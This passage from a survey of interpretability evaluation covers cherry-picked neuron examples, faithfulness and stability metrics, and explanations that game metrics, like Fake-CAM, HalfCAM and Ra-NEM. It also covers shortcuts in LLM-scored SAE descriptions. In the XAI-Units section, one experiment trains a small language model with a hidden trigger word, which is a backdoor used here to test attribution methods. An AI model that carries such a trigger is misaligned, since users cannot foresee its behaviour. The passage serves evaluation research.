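| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Neurons did no better than arbitrary mixtures. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. At least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of the randomly assembled sets.

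The patterns in the top sentences were mostly real. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so what the top sentences have in common changes with the dataset. It is a mistake to infer that a neuron detects songs because its top ten sentences are about songs. This mistake can happen without cherry-picking, since a fixed rule chose the sentences here.

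*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from networks that have learned nothing. It is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent brain responses because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. In the paper's own experiment, parts of a BERT with random weights correlate with whether a film review is positive. The paper cites other reports of plausible explanations from random networks, including some produced with sparse autoencoders, and recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) goes further and requires two checks against chance results before interpreting a model's neurons.

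### Claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability researchers too rarely make claims specific enough to be proved wrong. Their example is neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as curves. Nobody can test the claim that such neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function, because nobody has said what would count against it. The claim that such neurons exist is testable, but it is weak unless someone works out how many would appear by chance. Example outputs usually support this second kind of claim.

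A better claim predicts that disabling the network's curve neurons will lower its accuracy. The strongest version predicts that accuracy on round objects will fall in proportion to how selectively the disabled neurons respond to curves. It is also tested against a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves across many neurons at once.

Such experiments can contradict an appealing explanation. One group had found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text. Leavitt and Morcos cite a later study in which disabling the neuron had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment.

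A saliency map that highlights a cat's ears can be tested the same way. The author might predict that blurring the ears will lower the "cat" score more than blurring an equally large patch elsewhere on the cat, in at least 80% of 200 new photographs. Testing this prediction requires the new photographs, because the map only suggests it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that researchers who intervene on a model's internals make falsifiable claims more often than others do. It adds that a proper test needs a stable part to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure, which current methods often lack.

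### Partial repairs

Random sampling is the easiest way to avoid selective examples. Researchers fix a rule before looking, such as the first 20 test images after a shuffle, and show every result. If six of the 20 look good, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 15% to 52%. That range is wide, but it rules out a method that works 90% of the time. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose their neurons at random and listed all the patterns they found in an appendix.

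Publishing failures helps too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) prints five descriptions of the same feature inside the language model Apertus-8B, each from a different run. One is "Biographical information, often including names" and another is "Specific names, places, or technical terms". On one automated interpretability score they range from −0.47 to +0.53, so printing only the best one would have made the feature look well understood. That description also ranked last of the five on another score.

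Researchers should also report failed analyses. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studied circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly carry out a given behaviour, and registered its plan before the main experiment. It found that conclusions flipped 73% of the time under different defensible choices of analysis, and it reported that one of the seven planned discovery methods would not run.

Showing every output lets readers count the failures themselves, but it only prevents selective choice of examples. A thousand maps from Guided Backpropagation could all look convincing, and readers would need to compare them with maps from a randomised network to see whether they depend on what the network learned. Someone who read every top-activating sentence from Quora could still mistake neuron 221 for a detector of song titles.

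## Computed scores of faithfulness, stability and size

A computed score compares an explanation with the model, regardless of what a reader expects to see. Researchers run the model on altered inputs and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. For feature attributions, most of these scores measure faithfulness. Others measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, or how short it is. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 metrics in 41 families.

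### How the main scores work

Deletion starts from the full input and removes features one at a time, beginning with the one the explanation ranks highest. The model runs again after each removal. If the explanation has found the features that matter, the output should fall quickly. For an input with d features, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, define the score as

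Deletion = f(top 1 removed) + f(top 2 removed) + … + f(all d removed).

The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's outputs as features are removed from the input, most important first. A lower score is better. The insertion score uses the same measure as features are added to an empty input in the same order, so a higher score is better.

Neither procedure can really remove a feature. A network built for images of 224 by 224 pixels needs a value for every pixel, so researchers fill the gap with a replacement such as black, the average colour, a blurred copy or random noise. Both scores therefore rely on the assumption that the replacement carries no information and that the model responds to the altered image much as it would to a real one.

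A second family of scores changes one feature, or one group of features, at a time:

drop of feature j = f(x) − f(x with feature j replaced).

The score is the correlation between these drops and the numbers in the explanation, from −1 to 1. Unlike deletion, which depends only on the order of the features, an ordinary correlation also depends on the size of the numbers. The score makes the same assumptions about the replacement as deletion does, and also assumes that features act separately. Suppose a model outputs the larger of a and b, and both are 1. Replacing either one alone with 0 changes nothing, so neither feature appears to matter, but replacing both takes the output from 1 to 0.

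Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, deals with the strangeness of patched images. Picard and colleagues summarise their argument: when performance falls on inputs unlike the training data, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused it. ROAR uses the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top share t with a fixed value, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The score is

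ROAR(t) = test accuracy of the network retrained with the top t removed.

Researchers repeat this for several values of t and compare the results with those from removing pixels at random. A good method should make accuracy fall faster than random removal does. The new network's training data contained blanked-out pixels throughout, so they are no longer unfamiliar input.

ROAR requires a full training run for every method and every value of t. It also assumes that the retrained network can be used to learn about the original one. If a dataset has two identical columns and the model uses only the first, a faithful explanation gives the first column all the credit. When ROAR removes that column, the new network learns from the second and accuracy does not change, so the correct explanation gets a poor score.

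Stability scores ask how far the explanation e moves when the input moves a little:

largest value of ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ over inputs x′ close to x.

A lower score means a more stable explanation. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version based on relative changes. Its method makes 50 small random changes to each input and keeps only those that leave the quantity being explained almost the same. This assumes that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations, which is doubtful if the slope of the model's output changes abruptly. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that stays at 0 until x reaches 100 and then rises. Just either side of 100 the output is almost the same, but the slope jumps from 0 to 1, and so does any explanation based on the slope. An explanation can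 also be perfectly stable without reflecting the model, as with a map that highlights the centre of every image.

Size can be a simple count of the features listed, or an entropy, which measures how evenly the explanation spreads its importance:

size = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ = |eⱼ| / Σ|e|.

The entropy of a feature attribution is 0 when one feature gets all the attribution and ln n when n features share it equally. Using low entropy as a sign of a good explanation, like using LIME's complexity penalty, relies on the assumption that people find shorter explanations easier. An explanation that names only one feature gets a perfect score even if it names the wrong feature.

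### A worked example of the replacement value

The model f = 3a + 2b outputs 5 when a = b = 1. Replacing a feature with 0 lowers the output by 3 for a and by 2 for b, so a matters more. If the replacement value is instead 0.9 for a and still 0 for b, the drops are 0.3 and 2, so b matters more even though the model is the same.

| Replacement for a and b | Drop for a | Drop for b | Deletion score, a removed first | Deletion score, b removed first |
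|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| 0.9 and 0 | 0.3 | 2 | 4.7 + 2.7 = 7.4 | 3 + 2.7 = 5.7 |

Lower deletion scores are better, so an explanation that ranks a first scores better in the first row, and one that ranks b first scores better in the second. If an explanation assigns 3 to a and 2 to b, its correlation with the drops is +1 in the first row and −1 in the second.

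The value 0.9 is plausible because researchers often replace each feature with its average, and a might average 0.9 in the data while b averages 0. Using 0 as the replacement shows what each feature adds compared with having none of it, while using the average shows what makes this input unusual. Both comparisons are sensible, but they give different results. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that an attribution is meaningful only relative to choices like this one, and that papers should state them.

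Picard and colleagues show that the best order for deletion also depends on the replacement in any linear model. When the replacement is 0, the best order follows each feature's weight multiplied by its value, which several methods compute, including Integrated Gradients. When the replacement adds random noise to the feature, only the weights matter. With a = 0.5 and b = 1 in the example, the first rule ranks b first (2 against 1.5) and the second ranks a first (3 against 2). This dependence on the replacement holds, but Picard and colleagues also conclude that the plain gradient is the best method under noise, which requires noise that lowers the features on average. The noise in their proof lies between 0 and 1, so it raises the features and reverses the best order.

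They found the same instability in a real network. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and changed only what replaced the deleted pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods changed so much that a researcher could favour one method by choosing the replacement.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The insertion ranking was much steadier in the same experiments, but for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues measured each patched image's distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation, and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside what the network had learned to handle. The score therefore mostly rewards methods that get back to familiar images in as few steps as possible. Deletion starts from a real photograph and gets most of its score before the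 image becomes too unlike the training images.

Replacements that removed more information also made stranger images, and none of the usual ones avoided this trade-off. When Picard and colleagues gave the network blank images, made entirely of replacement values, it still confidently assigned most of them to a class.

Filling the deleted region with realistic content from an image generator can make a faithful explanation fail the deletion test. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation ranks the snow first, so the test removes it, but the generator fills the hole with more snow and the output hardly changes. They prefer a replacement image tailored to each network, optimised until the activity entering the network's last layer is zero. This removed more information than standard replacements that made the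 image equally strange. However, using a different replacement for each network makes their scores harder to compare.

### Metrics that rank the same methods differently

If several metrics all measured faithfulness well, they would roughly agree on which methods are faithful. Schiller and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) as finding that faithfulness metrics can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent with one another. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) cites the same work for three choices that affect the result: what replaces the removed features, how many removal steps there are, and whether removal starts with the most or the least important features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also notes that studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about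 which method is most faithful.

Some metrics also resemble the methods they evaluate. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024) reports that the M4 benchmark paper acknowledged that LIME works much like one group of the benchmark's deletion metrics, so those metrics may favour it. Both alter the input and measure how the output changes. A high score may therefore show only that the method and the metric work in a similar way.

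Schiller and colleagues' results show how far properties can diverge. They explained a model's uncertainty about its predictions rather than the predictions themselves, so the numbers may not apply to ordinary attributions. The model rated wines from 11 chemical measurements. The table compares four of their methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer.

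| Score | LRP | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Stability (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Size (lower is better) | 1.72 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Rank agreement between repeated runs (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

SHAP comes last on deletion and size but first on stability by a wide margin. Yet two runs of SHAP on the same wine ranked the measurements in practically unrelated orders, so choosing a method by stability alone would have meant choosing the one whose rankings were closest to random. This is probably because SHAP spread importance almost evenly across the 11 features, as its size score is close to the maximum of ln 11, or 2.40. A nearly even explanation barely changes when the input changes, but the order of its nearly equal values is random.

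Two metrics meant to measure the same property can disagree. Schiller and colleagues used two scores for whether added uncertainty shows up in the right features, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

### Meaningless maps with good scores

GradCAM is a type of saliency map called a class activation map, or CAM. Researchers often judge CAMs by Average Drop. They multiply the image by the map, so that regions with low map values go dark, and measure how much the model's confidence drops. A small drop supposedly means the map kept the regions that mattered to the model's prediction.

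*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) tested this with Fake-CAM, a method designed to give no useful information about the image. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes Fake-CAM as giving the same weight to every pixel except one. Multiplying an image by this map changes almost nothing, so the model loses almost no confidence. Fake-CAM's Average Drop was between 0.15 and 0.38% across tests. It also scored a perfect 100 for coherency, which compares the map with a second map drawn from the masked image.

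The 2021 paper's remedy was to combine Average Drop and coherency with a penalty for large maps, in a score called ADCC:

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − size) + 1/(1 − drop)),

where size is the average brightness of the map. Fake-CAM lights up everything, so its size is close to 1 and its ADCC falls to about 0.0001, on a scale where 1 is best. But someone who knows the formula can get round it. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, built HalfCAM, which gives every pixel 0.5 except for one at 0 and one at 1. Its size is about 0.5, and a network can usually still recognise a photograph at half strength. With perfect coherency and no drop, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. On 1,000 photographs and four networks, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of genuine methods.

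HalfCAM did badly on a stricter test called ROAD. This test removes 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important, and fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. The score is the average difference in the model's confidence between the two removal orders. A constant map can't rank the pixels usefully, so the difference is small. ROAD uses only the ranking, so it can't detect whether a map exaggerates or flattens the differences in importance between pixels.

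### Training an explanation on its own test

Fake-CAM was designed by hand to exploit a weak metric. In October 2026, Møller and colleagues published Ra-NEM, which optimises the insertion and deletion areas directly. They add a second network that takes the model's internal activity as input and outputs a map. At each training step they pick a random number k, keep the k pixels ranked highest by the map, and replace the rest with black, a blurred copy or noise. They then adjust the second network to raise the probability the model gives to its original prediction. Averaged over all values of k, this probability is the area under the insertion curve. Selecting the top k pixels gives no useful gradient because the cut-off is abrupt, so training uses a smooth approximation.

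They trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. The score is insertion minus deletion, so higher is better.

| Model | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the image and averages the results, and NEMt is an earlier trained method. Ra-NEM ranked first on three of the four models and fifth of nine on VGG16, and it was about 3,000 times faster than RISE.

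A high score on these curves is some evidence of faithfulness if the method wasn't designed around them, but Ra-NEM was trained on the score, so its high score mainly shows that the training worked. It also shows that on new photographs, the pixels Ra-NEM ranks highest preserve the prediction well when something bland covers the rest, which could be useful in itself. But the pixels that best produce the answer "dog" on a blurred background need not be the ones the model relied on in the full photograph, and a network trained on the score could do equally well by finding either kind.

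Møller and colleagues have some evidence that Ra-NEM did not merely adapt to particular replacements. On a test that used black and blur, a version trained on ConvNeXt with noise alone scored 0.465, against 0.468 for a version trained with all three replacements. Ra-NEM's maps also changed when the researchers randomised the model's weights. On ResNet50, blacking out the 17% of the image that Ra-NEM ranked highest was enough on average to change the predicted class, against 24% for RISE. This last test is close to the training target, which also removes pixels in order and replaces them with black. Møller and colleagues did not try Ra-NEM on a model whose workings were known in advance, which would have been a more independent test.

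They also concede that one ranking may not suit every k. Suppose a model gives 0.5 if it sees c and 1 if it sees both a and b. The best single feature is c, but the best pair is a and b, so no ranking can be right for both. They consider the condition that rules out such cases unrealistic for many models. Optimising the area then produces a compromise between values of k.

### What the scores are good for

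The scores are still useful despite these failures, because they test something that readers cannot see. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The model learns to rely on the cross. A radiologist would probably reject a map that highlights the cross, but covering it and watching the output shows within seconds whether the model relies on it.

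The scores also take little computation, so researchers can apply them on a large scale, and anyone with the same model, images and settings can repeat them. Picard and colleagues scored 14,000 explanations with 11 replacements in their insertion tests. No experiment with people could check so many, and without that scale nobody would have noticed how much the ranking depends on the replacement.

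Computed scores are most convincing when they are bad. If an explanation attributes most of the output to one feature, but changing that feature to a range of realistic values never changes the output, the explanation is false, at least for changes of that kind. A good score is weaker evidence, because a method can also get one by producing a flat map, by resembling the metric, or by being trained on the test. An accurate explanation can fail if the altered inputs are unrealistic or the feature has a duplicate, so researchers should repeat the test with several replacements and with groups of features before they reject a method.

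### Models with known answers

Another approach is to build a model whose workings are known and check whether the explanation matches them. XAI-Units does this with small hand-built networks, each with one peculiarity, much as programmers test software one function at a time. Lee and colleagues ran seven methods on 1,000 inputs per network and repeated each test five times. The table gives the average squared error against the known answer for six of the methods, so lower is better.

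| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting features | Meaningful zero | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

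Every method in the table solves the weighted sum, but the other columns show specific weaknesses. In the network with conflicting features, one feature can cancel another, as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. This pushes the gradients inside the network to zero, so the gradient-based methods give both features a score of 0. In the "meaningful zero" network, a value of 0 carries information, as a heart rate of 0 does. Input × gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so it always gives a feature with a value of 0 a score of 0. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same kind of quantity, so the gap between them probably reflects how well each estimates it.

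One test revealed a fault in the popular Captum library's implementation of DeepLIFT that a reader could not have detected by looking at the attributions. Some inputs to the tested network add the same amount to every class's score, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. Captum's DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, while input × gradient and Integrated Gradients had 0. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong case. The error fell to 0 when they applied the step as DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended.

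They also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. Removing one word at a time assigned 100% of the credit to the trigger. Shapley value sampling assigned it 67%, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. The perfect score is unsurprising, because a trigger is practically defined as a word whose removal changes the response. With a version of the model that responded less reliably, no method assigned more than 8% of the credit to the trigger.

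Results from hand-built networks may not carry over to trained ones. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same data, DeepLIFT's error with conflicting features fell from 0.175 to 0.061, while KernelSHAP's rose from 0.470 to 0.574. Known answers also depend on the choice of replacement. XAI-Units mostly defines the right answer by setting features to 0, so its answer would match the first row of the worked example.

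Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built their test data to avoid unfamiliar inputs. They started from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds made of parts such as wings, beaks and tails, whose training images include birds with parts missing. Removing a wing therefore doesn't produce an unfamiliar image, and the drop in the network's output shows how important the wing is. They turned the birds into silhouettes and into time series that trace each outline, and added a table of numbers with three features. On a measure of overlap with the true importance, where 1 is perfect, the best method reached only 0.38 on the silhouettes and 0.52 on the time series. Metrics can also disagree about which method is best even when the true importance is known. LIME had the worst overlap on the silhouettes but the best results on the two other measures of agreement with the true importance.

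On the table of numbers, the plain gradient scored 0.98 and no other method exceeded 0.79. This gap is probably due more to the test than to the gradient. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined a feature's true importance as the change in output when the feature falls by one hundredth of its range, which is nearly the slope that the gradient gives. Several of the other methods measured importance from a reference of 0, which is a different quantity.

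Metrics can also be tested on images where the correct explanation is known. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trained four networks to name the shape. The backgrounds gave no clue to the shape, and the networks were about 99% accurate, so the researchers treated the shape's pixels as the true explanation. They then ran ten attribution methods and checked which metrics gave high scores to the maps closest to that explanation. Average Drop agreed least with the true explanation, both on these images and on FunnyBirds. Their own metric, ARCC, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop, did best on the shapes. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. However, the test assumes that the networks used the whole shape. A network might recognise a triangle by one corner, and a map that marked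 only that corner would be faithful but would match the assumed explanation less well.

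## Scores given by language models standing in for readers

Deletion and similar tests work on attributions because attributions consist of numbers. An explanation in words has to be interpreted by a reader before it can be tested. For example, someone must decide which texts the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" covers before using it to predict anything. A large sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, far more than people could read about, so researchers have used language models as readers. They also use language models in place of participants in studies of explanations, and as judges that rate how good an explanation is. All of these scores measure how a model responds to an explanation, so they are evidence about people only if people would respond in a similar way.

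### From an internal feature to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) published an open version of the usual pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a language model over 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they gave a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 short excerpts with the active tokens highlighted and asked it for a concise description. One feature was active in phrases such as "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The model described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return. Another model, the scorer, then read only the description and predicted where the feature was active in new excerpts.

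Researchers put this prediction task to the scorer in three main ways. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature is active at every token. If a is the true activity at a token, â is the prediction, and m and m̂ are their averages, the score is the correlation

r = Σ(a − m)(â − m̂) / √(Σ(a − m)² × Σ(â − m̂)²),

which runs from −1 to 1. In detection, the scorer reads a whole excerpt and says whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt carry marks, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens fit the description. Detection and fuzzing produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers often summarise as

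balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active excerpts answered "yes" + share of inactive excerpts answered "no").

A scorer that always says "yes" gets 0.5, however many active excerpts the test contains.

| Score | What the scorer predicts | Range | Cost per 100,000 features, with Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Strength at each token | −1 to 1, chance 0 | $3,600 |
| Detection | Whether an excerpt activates the feature | 0 to 1, chance 0.5 | $588 |
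| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the right ones | 0 to 1, chance 0.5 | $676 |

The scores pick up different errors. A description that names the right words but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. They also found that descriptions written from a feature's strongest examples are specific but miss much of its weaker activity, which was the critic's complaint about the Golden Gate label. Testing only on strong examples would not reveal what these descriptions miss. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that choices within the pipeline affected the scores more than the SAE's design did.

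### Scoring without reading the explanation

A high score should mean that the description helped the scorer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this with rules that use only how the test was put together, not the description or the text. The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions and scores for SAE features. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early language model, with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs among them. A typical run has 20 excerpts in which the feature is active and five in which it is not.

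The software marks the two kinds of excerpt differently. In an active excerpt, it marks only the tokens with at least 30% of that excerpt's peak activity. In an inactive excerpt, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the active excerpts, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens below the 30% threshold, so inactive excerpts get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. In one run, every inactive excerpt had two marks and every active excerpt had one. Anyone who noticed this could have answered all 25 items correctly without knowing what the feature was supposed to detect.

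Chen's rule answers "yes" unless an excerpt has the same number of marks as the inactive excerpts. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. However, the rule used extra information, since Chen supplied the number of marks on inactive excerpts. A second rule doesn't need that number and answers "yes" to any unlabelled excerpt with fewer marks than the largest count among the unlabelled excerpts in the run. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, where it scored 0.905, and then registered a test of it, without further changes, on 500 new features.

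| Data | Rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first 500 features | Told the count | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2, 500 new features | Not told | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Gemma, 27 runs | Told the count | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Gemma, 27 runs | Not told | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The last difference is too uncertain to count as a win for the rule. Neuronpedia also does not store which tokens carried marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. Running a fixed version of the scoring software gave the same marks on every item, but nobody outside Neuronpedia knows exactly which version the site used.

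Simulation data also contain shortcuts that allow good scores without the description. Neuronpedia's stored excerpts are 17 tokens long, and the feature's activity peaks on the middle token in 91% of them. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activity. Chen also trained a small network to predict activity from these excerpts, and it reached 83% of its usual score when trained and tested without descriptions.

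This does not prove that the language models took the shortcuts. Chen compared active excerpts within the same run and found that neither of the two stored scorers was less likely to accept those with the suspicious number of marks. One scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted active excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, but such excerpts may be harder to judge. Chen then gave inactive excerpts marks drawn from the same distribution as the active ones. The counting rule's score fell to chance (0.499), while that of the other scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. Llama had evidently not been counting marks. This could not be inferred from its original score, because counting marks would have scored even higher.

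The remedy is to make the shortcuts useless and to report what remains. Chen recommends four checks:

- Report the best rule that ignores the explanation beside every score, on the same items.
- Cut excerpts at random positions, keeping the marker that opens a text, since a feature's activity can change drastically without it.
- Draw the marks on inactive excerpts from the same distribution as those on active ones.
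- For simulation, report how well the scorer ranks tokens within an excerpt, separately from how well it tells active excerpts from inactive ones.

A score counts as evidence about the explanation only if the scorer beats the best such rule when given the real explanation and fails to beat it when given another feature's explanation. Scorers can meet this standard. Jev is a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. On new 64-token excerpts cut at random positions, it reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones.

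Chen did not show that published rankings of features or methods are wrong. Jev's scores for 49 features on the stored excerpts and on the new ones had a rank correlation of 0.732 (1 would mean the same order), and the registered test did not show that the position shortcut had reordered them. In one published comparison, an SAE with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher than one with 16,000, and removing the mark cues changed the gap by only 0.004. But the registered test was weak. When Chen planted a position cue in half the features, the test did not detect it in any of 200 trials. The rankings may be sound, but the absolute scores are weak evidence of how good the descriptions are.

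### Good scores from random networks

A description can also be accurate, and score well for that reason, without revealing anything about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the weight-randomisation test for saliency maps to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. The trained and random versions of the largest model scored about the same, while the gap was clearer in small models.

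The scores did measure something, because they fell close to chance in a control that gave the trained model a new random code for each token every time it appeared. In the networks with random weights, by contrast, a word always enters as the same code, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on that word, and a scorer told the word will predict the feature well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. Features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks covered more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers handle more abstract concepts. The descriptions of the random networks may be accurate, but they describe the input text, so a user would be wrong to take them for learned concepts.

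Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction used to rebuild the model's activity. In one version, they kept every decoder direction close to its random starting point. GPT-4o-mini then described 200 features and, for each, judged 50 excerpts where the feature was active and 50 where it was inactive. Its average accuracy was about 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

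This result is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because the score depends only on when a feature is active, and the encoder that decides this was free to learn. "Close" to the starting point also allowed a change of direction of up to about 37 degrees. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values and let only its activation thresholds and the decoder learn, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so the score can detect some kinds of randomness. They present their work as a criticism of current evaluation, not a judgment on SAEs, and recommend comparing any new SAE with these partly random ones.

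### Higher scores and better control

Researchers often want to use features to change a model's behaviour, as Anthropic did when it turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores are better for this. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure usefulness, they turned up individual features while the model wrote and had a language model rate the text from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the intended concept, followed the instruction, and was fluent.

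The rank agreement between the two scores, Kendall's τ, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). This means that in about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered the model better, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among the sparsest SAEs, τ was 0.54, but at two of the least sparse levels it was slightly negative. When the researchers selected the features whose amplification most changed the model's next-word predictions, steering improved by about half and the link with interpretability disappeared. A language model also gave the steering ratings, so neither score involves human judgement.

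Part of the gap arises because predicting when a feature is active differs from predicting what it does. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model write words related to reputation. This effect is easy to state, but the contexts that activate the feature have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. They proposed a separate score for descriptions of effects and found that features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on it. In *SAEBench*, a benchmark with eight measures of SAE quality, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) likewise report that better results on the usual proxies do not reliably bring better practical performance, and that automated interpretability often fails to distinguish between SAE designs.

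### How far people agree with the scores

Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The raters read a description next to an excerpt and chose one of four options, from "not related to the text" to an accurate account of the active tokens. Across 700 excerpts, the rank correlation between these ratings and the automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two scores that the team also devised, which require less compute, had correlations of 0.34 and 0.32. The raters judged whether a description fitted a text but did not have to use the description to predict anything, so the correlations do not directly measure what the raters understood.

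In a later experiment, Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*) gave people and language models the same task, which had a right answer. They showed five excerpts with some tokens highlighted. Four of the excerpts activated the same feature, and the task was to pick the one that did not. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 56 features from a small language model, people were right 65% of the time, and their accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Claude Sonnet 3.5's. On a smaller set of 40 features, the correlation between the two human raters was 0.87, so the model agreed with people about as closely as they agreed with each other. People mostly did somewhat better than the model, which suggests that it was not relying on patterns too obscure for humans.

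This is good evidence that Claude can stand in for people at finding features with a recognisable pattern. But the people were the paper's authors, who know SAEs well, and nobody saw a written explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether a description would help someone new to the subject. The highlighted tokens in the intruder were also chosen at random, so some intruders may have been identifiable by their odd highlighting, which is the kind of shortcut Chen looks for.

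### Models as study participants

Simulatability tests normally use human participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with language models to compare methods that explain a text classifier through concepts, which are patterns in its internal activity, each represented by a few words or a label. The language model reads a description of the task, sometimes with an overview of the important concepts. It may then see examples of the classifier's answers, with or without explanations. It then predicts the classifier's answers on new texts, which come without explanations because those could reveal the answers. The score is the share of predictions that are correct.

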